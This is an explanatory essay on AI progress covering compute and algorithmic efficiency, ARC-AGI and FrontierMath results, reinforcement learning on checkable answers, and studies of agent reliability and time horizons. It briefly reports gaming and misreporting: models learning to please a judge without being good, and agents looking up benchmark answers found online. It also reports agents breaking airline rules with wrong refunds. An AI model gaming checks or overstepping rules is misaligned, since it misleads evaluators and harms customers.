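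Even estimates that agree may be measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates that put progress at around three or four times a year, and argues that their agreement is a coincidence. Two of them concern the compute needed to train a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one, which has fallen mainly because small models learn from large ones.

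### Methods that work only at scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training small models with individual improvements switched on and off. These experiments could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, while an earlier estimate put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. The improvements also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7 times, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times more efficient than the old baseline.

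Most of the missing efficiency appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the size of the models. Their baseline was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the compute budgets of 2023, they calculated a gain of 352 times from the switch to transformers and 3.7 times from Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute. Everything else they counted added a gain of 2.6 times. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that comes from the first two changes, which matter more as models grow.

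The largest network they trained had 29 million parameters, so extending the trend to 2023 is a large extrapolation, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. They also did not test the effect of training data, which *Pretraining progress is mostly data* examined in a small experiment comparing model recipes and text collections from 2019 with those from 2025. Read naively, its result suggests that better text explains most of the progress before reasoning models, and that improvements to the models mattered much less. The two findings are quite compatible, since transformers date from 2017 and both experiments found only modest gains from later changes to the model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes both possibilities seriously and adds that relaxing some usual assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

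If Gundlach is right, there is no single answer to how much of the progress came from compute and how much from methods. The transformer was a new method, but it would have brought only a modest improvement without much larger compute budgets, and much of the extra compute would have been wasted without it.

### Compute for research

Laboratories also need compute to discover methods. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to serving customers or the final training of released models. The estimate relies on press reports. This spending explains how GPT-5 could need less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still cost more to develop. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including final training runs, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion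 in 2025.

A laboratory that runs short of chips can keep up its pace by hiring more people only if researchers can replace that compute. Otherwise, the new employees will mostly wait for machines. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team from the University of Chicago, reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. It found that the most important advances had required large amounts of compute to develop and confirm. A method that helps only at large scale will look unimpressive in a small experiment, and its inventors may well drop it.

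*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the extreme case in a formula, where C is capability, A the quality of the methods and T the training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 200 adds nothing until the laboratory has more compute. If T then rises to 200, capability reaches 40,000. Nobody believes the real relationship is this strict. The same paper also offers a different explanation for Gundlach's result. Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large compute budgets because their budgets were growing, and would have found other methods if compute had been scarce. No experiment has settled which explanation is right, since no leading laboratory has had to manage for long without more compute.

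### Data and power in late 2026

The formula requires text as well as chips. Hoffmann estimates that a model with 1 trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) charts the amounts that developers have used, which go up to 40 trillion. Another hundredfold increase in compute would therefore need several times more good text than any model on that chart used.

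Developers can reuse text, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same material about four times does little harm. But many large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Tramel argues that the amount of text they need grows with all their parameters, including the idle ones, and that repetition harms them sooner, after about two passes. The remaining option is text written by other models, which takes compute to produce and can pass on those models' errors.

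Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, looked for data shortages severe enough to stop rapid progress. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), it concluded that data shortages would slow progress without stopping it. This is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, but it makes the useful point that models may still have other data to learn from if web text runs short.

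Electricity is the other limit. OpenAI needed 15 to 25 megawatts to train GPT-4, according to outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, which is roughly 40 to 60 times as much. With the same chips and training time, the next tenfold increase would take about 9.5 gigawatts, the output of nine or ten large nuclear reactors. Better chips will reduce that figure, and a company can train for longer or spread a run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. But companies could make the early tenfold increases by buying more machines, and the next one also depends on power stations and transmission lines, which take years to build.

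Neither limit had stopped measured progress by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI applies Ho's method to new models in its Epoch Capabilities Index, on a different scale. The index put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 thirteen months later, according to Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). GPT-4 had scored about 126 in March 2023, so the yearly gain rose from about 10 points before GPT-5 to about 16 after it. The index cannot show how much of that gain came from compute and how much from better methods. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism.

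## The ARC-AGI puzzles: a test that scaling failed and later systems passed

The ARC-AGI puzzles come closer than Epoch's index to separating the effect of more computing from the effect of better methods. For about five years, developers trained ever larger language models in much the same way, and the models still did very badly on these puzzles, which most people find fairly easy. Then developers changed how they trained the models and how much computing each answer could use, and scores rose within months.

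### A new rule every time

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first puzzles in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in up to ten colours. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle typically has two to six pairs of grids as demonstrations. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

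In an invented example, the first pair shows a blue cell near the top of an empty grid, then the same cell on the bottom row. In the second pair, a blue cell drops to the bottom while a red cell in another column stays where it was. The new grid has a blue cell several rows above a red one. Neither pair shows what happens then, but most people will stop the blue cell on top of the red one, because they know that falling objects don't pass through other objects. The solver gets two tries, and a grid with one wrong cell gets no credit.

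Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by programming in what they know or supplying enough training data, so skill alone, such as Deep Blue's at chess, is little evidence of intelligence. The puzzles therefore assume only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can be counted, and each has a rule that should be new to the solver.

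People do well on the ARC-AGI puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. Some untrained people can therefore solve each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but a typical person might not solve them all.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

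GPT-3 solved none of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5, trained with several hundred times GPT-3's compute, reached only about 10%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75%, and 88% when OpenAI let it use far more test-time compute. OpenAI had trained the preview partly on the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed.

The table shows the best-known results on all three sets. The ARC-AGI-1 costs come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post. The ARC-AGI-2 costs come from ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run competitions and verify scores.

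| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75% | $200 per puzzle |
| | December 2024 | o3 preview, more compute | 88% | over $1,000 per puzzle |
| | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 per puzzle |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best model tested | 3.0% | – |
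| | December 2025 | Competition winner | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| | December 2025 | Refinement system using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 per puzzle |
| | July 2026 | Best verified system | 92.5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
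| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 for the test |

A refinement system asks a model for a solution, tests it against the demonstrations and has the model revise it, often many times. OpenAI reports a best score of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. The cost of reaching a given score also fell quickly. Eleven months after o3 scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro matched it for about a four-hundredth of the cost.

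ARC-AGI-3 replaces the still grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* sets out the scoring used at launch, in which each completed level earned

(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A system that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for the level, so trying moves at random earns almost nothing. ARC Prize also planned to stop a system after five times the human number of actions. Under that limit any completed level earns at least 4%, so an average of 0.37%, the best at launch, means that the first models failed to finish nearly all the levels. The human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players. By September, ARC Prize was comparing Astra with the median player who finished each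 level, which is easier to beat.

The ARC-AGI-1 results before o3 are among the best evidence against the fixed-method claim. A defender of the claim could answer that scores were rising and that models another thousand times larger might have passed. Nobody has trained a model that large, but the reasoning models that did pass didn't need to be that large.

### How reinforcement learning uses checkable answers

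OpenAI has published little about how it trained o3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a comparable method that uses reinforcement learning on a model that has already finished pre-training. Developers start with many problems whose answers they know. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning before each answer, and an ordinary program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then changes the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts less probable. The cycle repeats with the updated model and more problems.

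Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. If a right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. These differences set the direction and relative size of the changes to the model. No person has to explain why the two attempts worked. If they worked because the model checked its arithmetic, it becomes more likely to check on other problems too.

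If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a puzzle on 1% of its attempts has about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts, and a 47% chance in 64. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds occasionally, which probably explains why it became so productive only after years of larger pre-training runs. Those runs did little to raise ARC scores directly, but they produced models that reinforcement learning could improve.

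The loop also needs an enormous number of inexpensive checks that are hard to game. A program can compare a number with the correct one, run a piece of code or check a coloured grid in a fraction of a second. It cannot check whether a business plan is sound, and it may take years to find out in the market. Developers can train a second model to judge the answers, but the first may then learn to produce answers that score well without being any good. DeepSeek avoided such judges in its main experiment for this reason. Its model's score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to more than 70%.

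### Ord's estimates of the cost

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that this kind of training is very inefficient. A model gets feedback on every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens for a single right-or-wrong result. That result provides at most one bit of information, and less if it was predictable. Ord estimated that, for the same amount of computing, a model gains 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from reinforcement learning than from pre-training.

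Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses OpenAI's published graphs to estimate how much reinforcement learning improves performance. An improvement that took 100 times the test-time compute took about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. More generally, matching the gain from k times the test-time compute takes k² times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord guessed that reinforcement learning would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which had taken about 100 times the pre-training compute. Such growth would no longer be cheap, because by 2025 at least one developer was spending about as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training.

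One reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from predicting text is trivia such as names and dates, while a verdict on a proof bears directly on the ability the developer wants. Another reply is that the methods are still improving. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which drew on more than 400,000 hours of chip time, found that the training recipe affects both how quickly a model improves and how far. But the gains from any one recipe eventually levelled off, so the paper only partly supports Ord's critics. The graphs Ord used gave no numbers for compute and covered only one mathematics exam, so the millionfold estimate is little better than an informed guess.

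Ord is probably right that a fixed recipe scales badly. But the ARC-AGI-3 results, which came after his essays, make it hard to believe that the useful gains were nearly over by 2025. Outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning went into Astra, so they can't tell whether OpenAI found a more efficient recipe or spent as heavily on computing as Ord described.

### Compute spent on the answer

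Test-time compute helps in two ways. A model can reason for longer, which lets it catch and correct mistakes, or it can make many attempts and submit the most common answer. Suppose that 40% of attempts give the right grid, and the other 60% are scattered among wrong grids that each appear less than 10% of the time. With enough attempts, the right grid will almost always be the most common. But if 40% of attempts give the right grid and 50% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the model more likely to submit the wrong grid.

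The o3 preview scored 75% with six attempts per puzzle and 88% with 1,024. The second run used 172 times the compute and roughly halved the number of failures. If the cost rose in proportion, that run cost more than $30,000 a puzzle. The extra compute improved the score but made the system too expensive for ordinary work. Later models became affordable mainly because they needed much less compute.

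On ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning can save money. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that with the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its score from 17.5% to 62.7% and cut the bill from $38,166 to $26,098. The bill presumably fell because a model that understands a game needs fewer turns to finish it. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 35.2%, oddly better than at the low setting.

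### Thirty-seven points from the harness

On the day ARC Prize reported 62.7% for Astra, it also reported 99.9% for the same model with a different harness. The harnesses differ in what they carry from one turn to the next. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter harness, uses features OpenAI built for its own models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses long conversations instead of losing the older parts.

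Memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. On the games Astra solved in both, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

OpenAI had complained about the official tests in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly because the harness discarded its reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the two settings raised its score from 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were fair if developers reported them and their cost, but that harnesses containing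 knowledge of the benchmark were not. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an impressive improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

Chollet's distinction matters because a harness can contain the solution. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had written a special harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.6 won every level of the 25 public games, and that the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The test is meant to measure whether a player can discover the rules, and a player who follows a manual may do very well without discovering any of them.

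The adapter contains no such knowledge, so Astra's 99.9% is a legitimate measure of what the model can do with a memory. But somebody had to build that memory. The 37 points came from ordinary software around a finished model, with no extra training compute. In this respect Marcus was right about the importance of the harness, although most of the ability it made usable had come from training.

### Passing without being general

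Several much smaller systems also do well on the older puzzles. Cognizant, an IT services company, trained a 75-million-parameter model using only ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, and training and answering together took little more than four hours on one chip. A model with about 7 million parameters, described in the paper that won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025, scored around 45%. Good design can therefore replace an immense amount of compute on a narrow problem. Since neither model can write a sentence, a high ARC-AGI-1 score is poor evidence of general ability on its own. Both did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where Cognizant's single model solved about 17% of the puzzles and the 7-million-parameter model about 8%.

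Developers may also have trained their large models on puzzles like those in the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited Opus 5's score on that test to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did very well on a game with common mechanics and worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. Witness is only one small benchmark, but its results are a good reason not to assume that a test stays unfamiliar after its format becomes public.

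### Predictions that failed

In a 2024 podcast interview, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to language models. Afifi-Sabet repeated the criticism in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* and added that no language model had come close to the mark on Chollet's benchmark, which is no longer true. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems. But in the adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept track of the games in a compact algebraic shorthand it devised as it played.

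Sceptics who said that language models could never pass such tests were therefore wrong, but those who said that pre-training alone would not pass them have so far been right. A sceptic could stretch this distinction too far by calling every successful change a new method. But reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a substantial change, because it has a different goal from predicting text, uses different data and produced gains that years of enlarging models had not. The same companies also paid for it, so it supports the whole-budget claim about as strongly as it counts against the fixed-method claim.

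Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said, in a statement that OpenAI published with the model, that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize wrote in its report, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and said it had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and deterministic and have definite goals, unlike most work. People are also still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, averaged over the roughly 55 games in the set.

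### FrontierMath and its errors

Mathematics followed a similar course. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. That month the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that Astra had since solved the only problem still unsolved by any AI, and that Epoch considered the tier saturated.

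The two percentages come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) describes a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 in Tier 4. Some of the early failures may therefore have been correct answers that the test marked wrong. This can't explain much of the rise, however. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, and models had solved the sound ones at the same rate as the rest, the corrected score at launch would have been

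5% / 0.58 ≈ 9%

OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, though Epoch kept some back. This possible exposure makes a near-perfect score somewhat less impressive. The errors are also a problem for reinforcement learning, because training against a faulty answer key rewards wrong answers. If experts can make this many mistakes writing a mathematics test, where every problem has a definite answer, developers will find it even harder to judge work reliably when its quality is a matter of opinion.

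## AI agents: how far reliability trails capability

The scores on puzzles and mathematics are averages over problems with definite answers. A company that hands refund requests to an agent needs to know more than the average, because it must check every refund if it can't tell which ones the agent got wrong. The argument's second premise, that the spending has produced little usable software, therefore depends on reliability at least as much as on capability.

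### The Princeton study

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They took their four dimensions of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models released over 18 months. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026.

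Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that most people can answer but that take several steps, such as searching the web, opening a file and doing a calculation. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, with a simulated customer, a database of bookings and a list of company rules. An attempt succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

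Every agent tried every task five times under identical conditions. The team then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules. The team turned the results into twelve scores between 0 and 1. The table, from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks.

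| Dimension | Score | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs succeed or fail together | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Whether runs cost similar time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
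| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
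| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | 0.39–0.88 |

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did when someone reworded the instructions. One would expect the reverse from a human employee. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem.

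An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 20% that failed. Its discrimination score would therefore be 0.5, the same as guessing. No agent averaged above 0.75 on discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, without warning that it might be wrong, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused to pay, and a tribunal ordered it to compensate him.

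The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average can hide rare disasters, although the safety score is itself an average. One agent in the tracker broke a rule on 6% of tasks, and the severity of those violations averaged 0.53 out of 1. Its safety score was still about 0.97 (1 − 0.06 × 0.53). Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

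### Scoring repeated runs

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

If an agent runs a task five times, it scores 1 on that task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if the results split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

The preprint used a different formula:

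1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

Here s² is the sample variance, a measure of how much the runs differ. Its formula divides by one less than the number of runs, so with five runs s² equals 1.25 × p(1 − p). Every split result therefore gave 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the team's program raised to 0, while unanimous results scored 1. So the preprint's outcome consistency was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the conference version corrects it. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, still gives the older range of 30% to 75%.

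Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time but differ in consistency. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and fails on the rest scores 1 on either formula. If an agent instead has a 60% chance of success on every task, its expected score is about 0.23 on the corrected formula and 0.09 on the old one. A user could give the consistent agent the tasks it can do and handle the rest without it, but would have to check everything the inconsistent agent did.

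The formula scores consistent failure as highly as consistent success. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeded on 16.7% of attempts but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, because it usually failed a given task on every attempt.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

In late November 2026 the tracker had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and its newest model was still Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. Google's models give the clearest comparison between generations because Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists them by name. The scores below are averages over the two benchmarks.

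| Model | Released | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 79% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 53% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 71% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

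Between the two Pro models, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points and reliability by 0.04. GPT-5.5 is more than four times as accurate as the tracker's weakest agent, yet both have a consistency score of 0.72. GPT-5.5's reliability also varies with the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model gives it 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA but improved slightly on τ-bench. One plausible explanation is that an agent at an airline desk can take only a limited number of actions, whereas one searching the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

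Reliability started much closer to its maximum, however, so a rise of 17 points and a rise of 0.04 are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison is how much each measure's shortfall from a perfect score shrank. Between the Pro models, the failure rate fell by 45% and the reliability shortfall by 20%. Between the Flash models, the failure rate fell by 58% and the reliability shortfall by 44%. Reliability still trails by this measure, but for the Flash models the gap is much smaller than it looks in the study's graphs.

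### Problems with the measurements

Rabanser and colleagues wanted their scores to be independent of accuracy, so that an agent could not become "reliable" just by getting more answers right. As a result, an agent that hardly ever fails can still lose points for harmless reasons. Suppose an agent is 99% accurate. The corrected formula guarantees it an outcome consistency of at least (2 × 0.99 − 1)², or 0.96. If it is also fully robust, always reports 99% confidence and scores 0.7 for the similarity of its actions and costs, its overall reliability is about 0.93, which is still a good score. Nearly all of the shortfall would come from varying its methods and costs, which many users would not mind.

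The predictability score has the opposite fault, because it can rise even when an agent's confidence is no better at separating its successes from its failures. An agent that reports 100% confidence after every task gets a calibration score and a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this pattern, with 80% accuracy, a calibration score of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.81. Its discrimination was 0.54, barely better than chance and worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.65. Yet its predictability score was 0.19 higher, which accounts for more than half of its gain in overall reliability. The study therefore probably overstates progress in reliability, at least for this model.

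The benchmarks are also small and not entirely clean. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the 26 airline tasks has a standard error of roughly 8 percentage points, so small differences between agents mean very little. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the judge.

Errors in the answer key make agents look overconfident as well as inaccurate, because confident, correct answers get marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a predictability score of 0.56 on the full set of 50 airline tasks, compared with 72% and 0.78 on the 26 sound tasks. In many GAIA runs, agents had found copies of the test online and looked up the answers. The team blocked those copies for the final version. It also fixed a fault in the harness that had made every agent fail on Excel files.

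Each benchmark used only one harness, and a better one might have produced quite different results, as one did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, argues that the equal weighting of the scores is arbitrary, since a bank would care far more about harm than about varying costs. It also objects to using a language model to rate the severity of another model's mistakes when nobody has established how reliable those ratings are.

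These problems make the exact size uncertain, but they don't remove the gap. The more detailed results, such as the poor discrimination and the sensitivity to wording, are better evidence than the overall score because they don't depend on a choice of weights.

### Time horizons

In older branches of engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues did not use that definition because nobody can yet list the conditions for an agent that may encounter any web page or instruction. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a measure closer to that definition. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then records which tasks an agent completes and fits a curve of success against task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts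 success half the time. A 16-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the agent may finish much sooner.

An even chance of success is far too low for most delegated work. Toby Ord offered a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

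S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The formula is the same as the one for radioactive decay. A model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete a quarter of 32-hour tasks and an eighth of 48-hour tasks. Solving for t gives the longest task it could complete at a chosen success rate.

| Success rate | Longest task, for a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
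| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes |

On this model, an agent that can do two days' work half the time can be trusted with less than a minute and a half of work if only one failure in a thousand is acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that unsupervised high-stakes work requires accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%.

METR has measured shorter 80% horizons than Ord's formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 1 hour 33 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5 hours 9 minutes, but METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes.

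The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 2 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Over all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 8.3 hours and its 80% horizon about 1.4 hours, a wider gap than a single failure rate would produce. Its 99% horizon is only 3.4 minutes. But if the agent could recognize the hard tasks and decline them, it would be at least 99% reliable on the tasks it accepted, up to a length of 87 minutes. Recognizing hard tasks would therefore make the agent much more useful, even if its ability to do the tasks didn't improve.

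Estimates at very high success rates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. For Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes. A logistic curve, the kind METR uses, gives about 7 seconds when drawn through the same model's 50% and 80% horizons. METR also warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set has too few tasks of that length. Its revised tests put Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes in January, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR published results for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust, and it had released no newer horizon by early September.

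These numbers also include good news for defenders of scaling. The 80% horizon grew almost sevenfold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, which were released within about half a year of each other, though METR's revisions may account for part of the rise. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. If horizons at every success rate grew that fast and Ord's formula held, the failure rate on tasks of a given length would fall to a tenth in about 14 months. Agents would need roughly three years to go from a 16-hour horizon to 99.9% success on tasks that take a person a full working day.

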